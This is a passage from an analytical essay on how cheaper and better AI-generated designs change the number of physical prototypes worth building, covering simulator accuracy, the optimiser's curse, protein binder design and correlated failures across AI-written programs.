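De Treville and colleagues estimated the index of 0.4 from the returns of companies going public, and used it to study a venture-capital firm. Over 11 years the firm had received 3,631 proposals, evaluated about 700 of them and invested in 35. It turned away another 66 interesting proposals because its staff had no time to evaluate them. According to the model, evaluating these too, an increase of 9%, would have raised the value of the portfolio by about 3.5%. For an average venture-capital portfolio of $151 million, that is about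 $5 million, more than enough to pay for the extra staff.

Hardware prototypes may be less unequal than start-up companies. Physical performance usually has a limit, which is a reason to use the bounded column. But the financial value of that performance may have no limit, since a slightly better machine can sometimes win most of a market. A company would have to estimate the tail from its own past projects, which is difficult because outstanding results are rare. According to patent research cited by De Treville and colleagues, a curve fitted to the ordinary results will tend to underestimate the exceptional ones.

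Scherer simulated very unequal payoffs by throwing darts at a board with 100 payoffs on it. When a throw cost $8,000, about 20 throws gave the highest average profit. At $6,000 the best number was 50, and at $4,000 it was at least 100. Halving the cost therefore raised the best number at least fivefold, though he warns that a few huge payoffs dominated the results and made them erratic. The thrower collects every payoff that a dart hits, which fits a company that can sell many different products, such as a drug maker, much better than one that will use only one bracket in its machine.

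Drug makers have expanded their testing on this scale. Loch and colleagues describe how pharmaceutical companies went from making and testing perhaps five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands, after new equipment cut the cost per compound by orders of magnitude. That is the best historical support for the idea that cheaper trials lead to many more trials. But the saving was in making and testing compounds, and cheaper ideas for molecules would not have been enough to cause the increase.

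Online software companies are in a similar position, since they can show a new version of a page to some users at almost no cost. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) concludes that if experiments are free, firms should test many more ideas, with fewer users for each, and accept weaker statistical evidence. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* describes earlier work, applied to Microsoft's search engine Bing, in which the best strategy again depended crucially on how thick the tail of good ideas was. The comparison applies to machine parts only if they are very cheap to make and test.

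### Cheaper designs and better designs

So far AI has only lowered the cost of a design. It may also produce designs that are more likely to work, and this affects the number of prototypes differently. Take the light source again, with branches at €0.5 billion each:

| Chance that a branch works | 2% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches worth building | 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

If each branch has a 2% chance of success, the first adds €0.2 billion, which is less than it costs, so the company should not start. At 20%, it should build seven branches. At 50%, it should build four, which gives a 94% chance of at least one success. At 90%, a second branch is worth building in case the first fails, which is unlikely, but a third would add less than €0.1 billion.

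Better designs can therefore raise the number of prototypes worth building at first and lower it later. When the chance of success is 5%, the first branch barely pays for itself, but by about 9% the company should already build seven. The number stays at seven until the chance of success passes about 21%, then falls. An engineer who sees AI double the success rate needs to know the original rate to tell whether to book more or fewer prototypes.

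The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose AI halves the cost of each branch from €1 billion to €0.5 billion and raises its chance of success from 20% to 50%. The lower cost alone would increase the number worth paying for from four to seven, and the higher chance of success alone would reduce it to three. Together they leave it at four. The company's expected profit still rises from €1.9 billion to €7.4 billion, so counting prototypes alone would miss the benefit of AI.

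AI might improve the later designs more than the first. The formula assumes that every branch has the same chance of working, but a human team's fourth idea is often worse than its favourite. In a 1966 paper, Scherer advises building the most promising approaches first. If the chances are 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, only two branches are worth building at €1 billion each, because the third adds less than €0.7 billion. An AI that could supply three more designs as promising as the favourite would make four worth building, even if no costs fell. This may be a stronger reason to build more prototypes than the money saved on drawing them, provided the designs are not four versions of one idea.

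### Prototypes per project and in total

Better or cheaper designs can make it worthwhile to start projects that nobody would have attempted before. The total number of prototypes across a company or industry can therefore rise even if the number per project falls.

Suppose there are ten possible machines, each worth €10 billion if it works, and each branch costs €0.5 billion. A branch has a 20% chance of success for two of the machines and a 2% chance for the other eight. The industry builds seven branches for each of the first two, 14 in all, and none for the other eight. AI then raises the chances to 50% and 6%. The first two machines now need only four branches each, but the other eight have become worth attempting with three each. The total number of branches rises from 14 to 32, while the average for each machine attempted falls from seven to 3.2.

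If AI later raised the chance to 90% for all ten machines, two branches each would be enough, and the total would fall to 20. The total would keep rising only if people also found new machines worth attempting.

Cheaper design can make more projects worth attempting in the same way. If each branch of a machine project has a 6% chance of success and costs €1 billion, even the first isn't worth paying for, because it would add only €0.6 billion. At half the price, three branches are worth paying for. Scherer's calculations show that better odds have a similar effect. The $1,000 experiments broke even at a 1% chance of success only when a success brought in roughly $10,000 a year. Better odds made them profitable for considerably smaller benefits and reduced the number researchers needed.

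The total also depends on how many companies pursue the same machine. Scherer points out that when society gains much more from a new machine than its maker can charge for, more parallel attempts are worthwhile for society than a single company would find profitable. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to argue that some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but that too many firms may enter. The industry can then do too much research in total even though each firm does less than would be best for society. If AI made it easy for newcomers to design a light source, ten companies might each build two prototypes, and counting the prototypes at any one company would miss most of the increase.

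### The assumptions behind these numbers

All these calculations assume that one branch's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. If the designs share a flaw, further branches are worth less than the formulas indicate. If all the designs succeed or fail together, a second branch adds nothing, and the right number of light sources is one at any price up to €2 billion.

The rule also assumes perfect tests. A real test may pass a bad bracket or reject a good one. Loch and colleagues concluded in their 1999 draft that unreliable tests favour parallel work, but they concluded the opposite in the abstract of the version published in 2001. Their model is therefore poor support for either view.

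Finally, the formulas leave out what engineers learn from one build before starting the next. That learning is a reason to build fewer prototypes at the start. *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (Abernathy, 1971) found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and results in 21 actual projects, so ignoring learning may be a smaller mistake than it seems in projects like those. But Abernathy inferred the rate from a model of what managers chose and what happened. Engineers who can redesign a part overnight may also be able to use the lessons of a failure much sooner.

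## Choosing designs by simulation before anything is built

The formulas for the best number of prototypes mostly treated the candidate designs as equally promising, as if the toolmaker chose its brackets at random. If it has a thousand designs and money for only a handful of prototypes, it would do better to predict how each bracket will perform and build those with the best predictions. The value of the designs it doesn't build depends largely on how accurate those predictions are.

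### From thousands of files to a shortlist

In screening, software generates N candidate designs, and a simulation or learned predictor estimates how well each would perform. The team then builds and tests the k designs with the best estimates and uses whichever performs best in the tests.

An accurate simulation may be too slow to run on every design, so teams often use a fast, rough predictor first. Danesh and Wessels (2026), in *Data-efficient Bayesian-guided design selection from large candidate sets*, started with 50,000 patterns of holes for a thin, stretchy sheet and looked for the one whose resistance to stretching best matched a target. They ran a detailed simulation on less than half a percent of the patterns, each time choosing the one for which the prediction of their fast model, or *surrogate*, was most uncertain. They then used the surrogate to predict the behaviour of the rest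 and make a shortlist. Because the surrogate's accuracy is "inherently limited", they used the detailed simulation to make the final choice, and in most cases had to check only a handful of patterns. They built nothing, but they note that physical experiments could replace the detailed simulation.

### What a more accurate simulator is worth

Simulator accuracy, r, is the correlation between designs' predicted and real performance. At r = 1 the simulator ranks every design correctly, and at r = 0 its ranking is no better than random.

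Suppose the real quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. If the predictions follow a bell curve too, a design whose prediction is z standard deviations above average will really be, on average, r × z standard deviations above average. The highest of N predictions is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected real quality of the top-ranked design is therefore

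r × m(N)

The value of m(N) grows slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 designs, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. This gives the following expected quality for the top-ranked design:

| Simulator accuracy | 10 designs | 1,000 designs | 100,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 2.19 |
| r = 0.9 | 1.39 | 2.92 | 3.95 |
| r = 1 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.38 |

At r = 0.5, going from 10 designs to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the chosen bracket from 0.77 to 1.62, without the toolmaker building any extra prototypes. But 10 designs and a simulator with r = 0.9 give 1.39, which is nearly as good. If the toolmaker already has 1,000 designs at r = 0.5, raising r to 0.6 would help about as much as increasing the number of designs to 12,000.

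A cheap design generator also helps a company more when its simulator is accurate. Going from 10 designs to 1,000 adds 0.85 at r = 0.5 and 1.53 at r = 0.9.

### How many of the shortlist to build

The top-ranked bracket may not be the best, because the simulator's predictions are imperfect. Among designs with the same prediction, real quality varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 at r = 0.5 and 0.44 at r = 0.9. The toolmaker can find a bracket that is better than its prediction by building several. The next table gives the approximate expected quality of the best bracket when the toolmaker screens 1,000 designs, builds the top k and can identify the best of those through physical tests.

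| Simulator accuracy | Build 1 | Build 3 | Build 10 | Build 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| r = 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| r = 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The toolmaker should again stop when the next prototype would add less than it costs. Suppose a prototype costs as much as a tenth of a standard deviation in quality is worth. With a useless simulator, the toolmaker should build six brackets and may as well choose them at random, so the other 994 designs add no value. It should build four with r = 0.5, two with r = 0.9, and one with a perfect simulator.

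If the AI tool supplies 100,000 designs instead of 1,000, none of these numbers changes by more than one. The extra designs make the shortlisted brackets better, but the toolmaker is still about as unsure which one is best, and that uncertainty is why it builds more than one. The number of prototypes worth building therefore depends mainly on the simulator's remaining error and hardly at all on how many designs the tool supplies.

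This inference comes from a simple model that assumes r stays the same however many designs the software generates, but a long search for high scores can change r.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose all thousand brackets would really reduce the mirror's vibration by 30%, and the simulator is unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The bracket with the best prediction will appear to reduce vibration by about 46%, because the toolmaker has picked the largest favourable error among a thousand. Once built, it will reduce vibration by only 30%, and the engineers may wrongly blame the workshop for the difference.

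Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their main illustration, which has only three options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error if all three are equally good.

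The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the chooser then picks the best option more often. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to* the original article (2007) attributes the mistake to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as first published.

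Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what the chooser knew beforehand. In the normal model, this means moving each estimate towards the average and keeping only a fraction r² of its apparent advantage, which is a quarter when r = 0.5. At that value of r, the best of 1,000 raw estimates would put a bracket about 6.5 standard deviations above average, when its real advantage is likely to be about 1.6.

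If the simulator is equally reliable for every design, this adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged and only helps the toolmaker judge whether the best bracket is good enough to build. But if some predictions are less reliable than others, the less reliable ones need a larger adjustment, which can change the ranking. Danesh and Wessels similarly penalise patterns with uncertain predictions when they order their shortlist.

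Large searches tend to find designs of this unreliable kind. Suppose that 1% of the brackets have unusual shapes, for which the simulator's errors are six times as large as for ordinary ones (three standard deviations of real quality instead of half of one). A set of ten designs usually contains no unusual shapes, and the top-ranked bracket has an expected quality of about 1.3. A set of 1,000 contains about ten, and one of them ranks first roughly three times out of four, usually because of a large error. The winner's expected quality is then about 1.2, slightly worse than from the set of ten. If the toolmaker had discarded the unusual shapes first, it would have been 2.9.

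The magnesium stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned may be a mild case of the same problem, because an early version improved much less in a more detailed model than on the measure Astra was optimising.

### Wings that score well and cannot be checked

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with aircraft wings. In the benchmark, released in November, optimisation programs and AI agents search for the wing with the highest ratio of lift to drag at close to the speed of sound. Each wing is described by 38 numbers. A surrogate model called AeroTransformer estimates the ratio in about a second. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is a more careful check, which calculates the airflow around the wing and takes about 30 processor-core hours. Each search had to find a wing for one of three loads, using up to 4,096 quick predictions and 32 CFD runs.

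One method, plain screening, searched with the surrogate alone, then sent the 32 wings with the best predictions to CFD. CFD returned a valid score for none of them at the low load, 26% at the middle load, and 37% at the high load. The surrogate had learned only from wings on which CFD had worked, and it often predicted excellent scores for wings on which CFD failed.

Another method used the CFD results to reorder the same stored list of wings and did no better, because the whole list had the same weakness. A third method used the results to change which wings it proposed next. Its share of valid scores rose to 77% at both the middle and high loads but reached only 4% at the low load.

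The surrogate was still useful. When plain screening ended with a valid wing at the middle load, its ratio averaged 33.2, slightly better than the 33.0 of the method that changed its proposals. A program that used no surrogate averaged only 17.0 with the same number of CFD runs, although it lacked the 62 earlier CFD results that the other programs started with. A surrogate that takes little compute can therefore roughly double the performance of the chosen design, even if many designs selected with it fail the next check.

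Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on wings like those in the training data. On wings that the optimisers proposed, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75, and at the low load they were no better than guessing. The toolmaker faces the same risk if it measures r on last year's brackets and then relies on that figure for the most unusual shapes an AI tool can find.

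AI agents avoided many of the bad wings. Yang and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the surrogate and data on earlier wings, and let it write its own analysis code. Before the agents had seen any CFD results of their own, 64 of the 90 wings they recommended received valid scores. For each of the four programs that used the surrogate, between 7 and 13 of 30 wings received valid scores.

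One agent's record shows the optimiser's curse. Its first wing, swept back by almost 48 degrees, had a predicted ratio of 20.6, but the software could not divide the space around it into the small cells that CFD needs. The agent then reduced the sweep to 37 degrees. The surrogate predicted 18.3 for this second wing, but CFD gave 16.0. The third wing had a higher prediction, 19.1, but a lower result, 15.7. An AI that notices this pattern can learn to distrust high predictions for unusual shapes, so better AI may weaken the curse as well as produce more designs.

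The wings that failed might still be able to fly. Yang and colleagues changed the settings and reran 1,913 of the shapes that had failed at the cell-division stage, and 605 of them then passed it. Nobody built any of the wings, so the benchmark only compares a quick simulation with a slow one. A real wing could differ from both, particularly if they share an error.

### Asking a language model instead

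Some qualities, such as how easy a device is to use, are hard to simulate. *Predictive Prototyping* tested whether a language model could predict such qualities from a sketch and a short description. The researchers chose 12 designs that people had already built, including an electric go-kart, a small swarm robot and a model rocket. They used GPT-4o, an old model, and gave it access to more than 20,000 projects from the hobby website Instructables. They also asked 30 people who worked in design or engineering the same questions.

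With a single query, the model's predictions of performance had a typical error of 33%, compared with 109% without the Instructables projects and 385% for individual experts. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error to 22% for the model and 211% for the experts, but the researchers used a more lenient error measure for the averages, so averaging may have helped less than it appears. The experts were better at predicting usability problems.

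The comparison probably makes the experts look worse than they are. Some of them mistook the model rocket for a space rocket, which greatly inflated their errors. Several of the designs were also public, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Even a fair result on these 12 designs would be weak evidence of how well a model can screen similar designs. A model can correctly predict that a go-kart is faster than a swarm robot and still fail to identify the stiffest of a thousand similar brackets. The toolmaker needs predictions that correlate with actual stiffness within its own set of brackets. If those brackets differ by only 5%, a predictor with an error of 33% may rank them hardly better than chance.

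The researchers also had the model suggest improvements to the nozzle of a Dyson hairdryer, then built and tested the result. Airflow increased by 10%, against a predicted 10 to 15%, and noise improved by 3%, against a predicted 6 to 12%. The first result is at the bottom of its predicted range and the second is below it, as one would expect from the optimiser's curse, but two measurements are too few to show a pattern. The nozzle also moved more air than one made by a conventional generative design program, but it was louder. Dyson supported the research. The researchers warn that much less public data is available for complex systems such as satellites and rocket thrusters, so their method may work worse for those.

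### Sixty years of drug screening

Drug companies have screened far more candidates than any toolmaker, and their results are a good test of whether volume can make up for poor prediction. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that a new way of making molecules in the 1980s and 1990s increased the number one chemist could synthesise in a year by perhaps 800 times. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein by a factor of ten. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

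To explain the contrast, Scannell and Bosley built a model much like the bracket model above. Each candidate drug has a score on a screening test and a real value in patients, and they call the correlation between the two *predictive validity*. They calculated how many of the candidates that pass the test would succeed in patients. Over much of the range they studied, changing the correlation by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing the number of candidates tenfold, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times more candidates hardly helped.

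Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of their examples, finding each real success took 14 candidates with a single test that had a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row that each had a correlation of 0.6. A second test can make the selection worse if its results mostly match the first test's and predict little about patients. Likewise, agreement between two simulations should give the toolmaker little confidence if neither has a good record of predicting how real brackets perform.

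Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug companies' tests have become less valid over time. A good test for a disease soon leads to good treatments, so researchers stop using it and move on to diseases for which they have only bad tests. This is a hypothesis, and their model can show only that a modest decline in validity would have been enough to cancel the gains from higher volume. Other things changed too. For example, new drugs have to compete with the good ones already on sale, which makes success harder even if the tests are as good as before. The calculation is sound either way, and it is a strong reason not to judge a screening system by how many designs it can process.

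They think companies make this mistake because volume is easy to count and report to managers, while validity is "an educated guess at best". Nobody can measure validity by giving patients a large number of untested drugs. The toolmaker has a similar problem if it builds only its top-ranked brackets. If r is 0.9 across all thousand designs, the correlation between prediction and reality would be only about 0.5 among the ten with the best predictions, because their predictions are so similar. If r is 0.5 overall, the correlation among the top ten would be less than 0.2. Engineers who looked only at these ten could conclude that a good simulator was poor. To measure r properly, they would also have to build or find test results for some brackets that the simulator ranked as mediocre.

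### Protein design and the falling number of tests

Computer screening of protein designs has improved quickly enough to show how better screening affects the number of physical tests. Researchers often want a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target such as a molecule involved in a disease. A computer can propose any number of binders, but a laboratory has to make each one and measure whether it binds. Before deep learning, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, success rates were generally below 1% or even 0.01%, depending on the target. Early projects therefore tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs in the laboratory.

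Deep learning changed this within a few years. BindCraft, a widely used open program, adjusts a design until AlphaFold2, an AI system for protein structures, predicts with high confidence that it will bind. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that BindCraft's developers achieved success rates of 10 to 100%, depending on the target. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) introduced Chai-2, which designs antibodies and smaller proteins, and *BoltzGen* presented another general design program later that year.

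*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview ran the whole design process. The models chose where on each target to bind, installed the design software, screened their own candidates and submitted 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Shanehsazzadeh works at Anthropic, but two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing their rank or which model had designed them.

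| Designs | Tested per target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 10,000 to 100,000 | usually under 1% of designs bound |
| Chai-2, antibodies | up to 20 | 16% of designs bound, with at least one success for 50% of 52 targets |
| *BoltzGen*, nanobodies (small antibodies) | up to 15 | strong binders for 66% of 9 targets |
| Shanehsazzadeh, small proteins | 30 in each campaign | 27% of designs bound, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets |

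As prediction improved, laboratories went from testing tens of thousands of designs per target to testing a few dozen. This fits the formula, and it is the best evidence that abundant designs and better screening can reduce physical testing. The comparison is imperfect because the targets and types of protein differ. The software that generates designs also improved, as did the software that ranks them, so it is unclear how much of the change came from screening.

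Other results show that ranking matters. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, 27% of all designs bound their target, compared with 49% of the designs that the models ranked first for each target. Before the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh had tested the ranking score on 3,532 older designs, of which 391 were binders. The score achieved an average precision of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold3 (a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one roughly 0.1). The best available predictors are much better than chance but still make many mistakes, which is why teams test more than the top design.

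More computing may also have improved the selection. When Mythos Preview worked on 14 targets at once with a budget of $50,000, or about $3,600 per target, 26.7% of its designs bound. When it worked on one target at a time with $10,000 for each, 35.1% did. The larger budget per target may explain only part of the difference, because the sets of targets were not identical and the model could also focus on each target more.

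Accuracy varies greatly between problems. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes an independent test in which researchers used BindCraft as an ordinary user would, on proteins shorter than those it was built for. They found binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but detected no binding for their designs against PD-1/PD-L1, an important target in cancer treatment.

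The Chai-2 results give a similar reason for caution. If each antibody had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one success for 97% of targets, but the actual figure was 50%. Most of the successes must have been concentrated on the easier targets, while designs for the hard ones tended to fail together. For a hard target, ordering another 20 designs from the same program would probably help much less than the average success rate suggests.

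### How far molecules resemble machines

Companies screened more and more drugs with disappointing results, while protein designers soon needed very few tests, largely because they were trying to predict different things. The protein designers were predicting whether one protein would stick to another, a narrow question that a laboratory can answer in days. Whether a drug will help a patient depends on the whole body, and many proteins that bind well will never become useful drugs.

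Machines also vary in how well models predict them. The stiffness of the toolmaker's bracket resembles protein binding, and in one respect it is easier to predict, because engineers have long known the relevant equations. Scannell and Bosley recommend a term from physics, *domain of validity*, for the range of conditions in which a model can be trusted. An ordinary metal bracket is well within the domain of the usual equations, though a bad weld or a loose bolt may not be. A new light source is more like a drug in a patient. It depends on heat, contamination, wear and how many parts behave together, so a simulator that predicts each part well may still predict the complete source badly.

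Protein designers also have better data than most machine builders. AlphaFold2 was trained on a large public collection of protein structures, whereas companies usually keep their machines' test results private. A large toolmaker may have decades of such results and could use them to train a good predictor for parts like those it already makes. A newcomer with the same AI design tool but without those results would probably have to build more prototypes to be as confident in a design.

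Testing is also much cheaper for proteins, because the laboratories can make dozens of different designs by the same process and measure them side by side. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, ten would give a 96% chance of at least one success. Shanehsazzadeh still ordered 30 per campaign because the extra tests were affordable. Building 30 different light sources would be too expensive, however well the designs had scored.

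Finally, successful drugs are extremely rare among the molecules companies screen, and accuracy matters most when successes are rare. Scannell and Bosley warn that their figures would be different if many candidates were good. Most of the thousand brackets may hold the mirror adequately. If so, even a poor simulator would lead the toolmaker to a usable one, and accuracy would matter only for finding the best.

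In the simple model, a company that wants the best design should build about two brackets if its simulator's accuracy, r, is 0.9, and about four if r is 0.5. None of these studies measured r for a bracket or a light source, so the toolmaker would have to estimate it from its own records by comparing past predictions with test results, including those for parts that turned out badly.

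## When machine-generated designs fail for the same reason

To decide how many brackets to build, the toolmaker needs to know both how likely each one is to work and whether they would fail together. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one flaw makes several prototypes fail. The formulas for the best number of prototypes didn't account for this possibility.

### How a hundred designs can share one mistake

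If the written requirements give the wrong frequency for the machine's vibration, an AI tool could produce a hundred brackets that look quite different and all shake in the real machine. A simulator that treats bolted joints as perfectly rigid will overrate every bracket that depends heavily on its bolts, and those brackets will fill the shortlist. A model trained mostly on parts used in ordinary air might give every bracket a blind screw hole, which traps gas that slowly leaks into a vacuum. Even if all hundred designs are sound, a workshop can cut them all from one bad batch of titanium.

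In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the *coupling factor*, which explains why several failed. For the titanium brackets, the root cause is a defect in the metal and the coupling factor is the shared batch. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors back each other up, but both measure through the same pipe connection. If solids block that connection, neither sensor detects a dangerous pressure.

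Many of the coupling factors that Rausand lists, such as shared hardware, staff, procedures and location, apply equally to human designs. AI makes two others more likely, a shared designer and a shared simulator. A company that wanted ten designs used to need several engineers with different habits, but one model can now produce all ten. The company may then use one simulator to choose among them, and so favour designs that benefit from the same simulator error, as happened in the wing benchmark.

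### The light source with a shared flaw

At €0.5 billion a branch, seven versions of the €10 billion light source were worth building when each had an independent 20% chance of working. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the designs share a fatal flaw, and that each has a 40% chance of working if they don't. A single branch still succeeds 20% of the time. If c is the chance of the shared flaw and q is a branch's chance of success without it, the nth branch adds

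V × (1 − c) × q × (1 − q)^(n−1)

| Expected gain (€ billion) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent branches | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Possible shared flaw | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Only three branches are now worth building. They have a 39% chance of producing a working light source, and building more cannot raise that chance above 50%. The expected profit is €2.4 billion, compared with €4.4 billion for seven independent branches. If a company overlooked the shared flaw and built seven, its expected profit would be only €1.4 billion.

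The possible flaw also weakens the effect of cheap design. At €1 billion a branch, the company should build two, so halving the cost adds one branch, compared with three when the branches were independent.

Reliability engineers call the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause the *beta-factor*. A light source branch fails 80% of the time, and the shared flaw accounts for 50 of those 80 percentage points, so the beta-factor is 62.5%. The next table varies the beta-factor while keeping each branch's chance of success at 20%.

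| Beta-factor | 0% | 10% | 30% | 62.5% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches worth building | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one works | 79% | 71% | 59% | 39% | 26% | 20% |
| Highest chance any number could give | 100% | 92% | 76% | 50% | 28% | 20% |

Rausand reports that a checklist of about 40 questions in the international standard IEC 61508 gives beta-factors between 0.5% and 10% for safety equipment. Values that low would hardly affect the number of light sources. But the standard covers equipment in service, whose designers have had time to remove mistakes that every unit would share. An untested machine is much more likely to fail because its design is wrong, so its beta-factor could plausibly be far higher.

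The model crudely assumes that a shared cause makes every part fail. A real flaw might ruin only sixty designs out of a hundred, which would make extra branches more valuable than they appear in the table. Rausand also criticises the model for holding the total failure rate constant, so that reducing shared failures in the model increases independent ones. Engineers who repaired the flaw in the light source would remove the shared failures without adding independent ones. Each branch's chance of success would rise from 20% to 40%, five would be worth building, and the expected profit would be €6.7 billion. The company could therefore pay up to €4.3 billion to make sure the flaw was absent, far more than it could gain from any number of extra branches.

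### A hundred brackets that perform alike

Brackets can all work and still be too similar for a choice among them to be worth much. Suppose their quality follows a bell curve and any two have the same correlation, ρ. Each bracket's quality then has a part that it shares with all the others and a part of its own. Picking the best of n brackets improves only the second part, so the best is on average

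√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

standard deviations above the average bracket, where m(n) is again the expected maximum of n independent draws.

| Correlation between designs, ρ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor √(1 − ρ) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Independent designs that offer as much as 100 of these | 100 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 3 |

At ρ = 0.75, the best of a hundred brackets is on average about as good as the best of six independent ones, and the best of ten thousand is about as good as the best of 23. Correlation also reduces the number of prototypes worth building. If each prototype costs as much as a tenth of a standard deviation in quality is worth, a toolmaker without a useful simulator should build six brackets if they are independent but only three if ρ = 0.75.

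The useful variety in a toolmaker's set of bracket designs depends on how closely the brackets' performances are correlated. Two brackets can look completely different but respond to heat in the same way because they use the same alloy. Counting the different shapes in the files can therefore greatly overstate that variety.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

Software engineers have studied common-cause failure in designs more thoroughly than most, because they can write many versions of a program and test each one a million times. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

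*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

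The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply copied each other's habits. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the requirements, and they suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system with triple redundancy, so the problem isn't confined to software.

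*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. In 429 of the million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs had the same error in geometry. The correct calculation used the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. An AI model that designs hardware could similarly apply a familiar formula to a hundred parts for which it is wrong.

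Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs of imperfect programs, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of those from the same agent. Partly independent versions were still well worth having, because a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In the worst combinations, though, the vote was wrong on 419 cases.

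*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger comparison. Twelve models, many of them small or old, wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

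### When every attempt fails

The toolmaker needs only one good bracket, provided its tests can identify it, while a vote needs most of the programs to be right. For prototypes, the important figure is therefore how often every design fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on the same mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Similarly, if there is a 50% chance that all the light sources share a flaw that makes them fail, trying more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 50%.

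Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models is not enough to predict how often they will all fail. Statistical models fitted to the pairs predicted a rate of 2.1 to 2.6%, about half the real one, though 17 problems are too few to measure the gap precisely. To see how this can happen, suppose three branches have four equally likely outcomes: all three fail, or only the first, only the second or only the third does. Each branch fails half the time and any two appear independent, yet all three fail 25% of the time. If the four outcomes were instead that none fails or that exactly two do, each pair would look the same, but the three would never all fail.

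Another of Chen's results is more encouraging for companies that build several prototypes. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, but at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. Programs that tried to predict which model to trust did little or no better than the best single model. The toolmaker can instead find the good bracket by physically testing several, so it can benefit from varied designs even if it can't predict which one will work.

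### Do different models have the same ideas?

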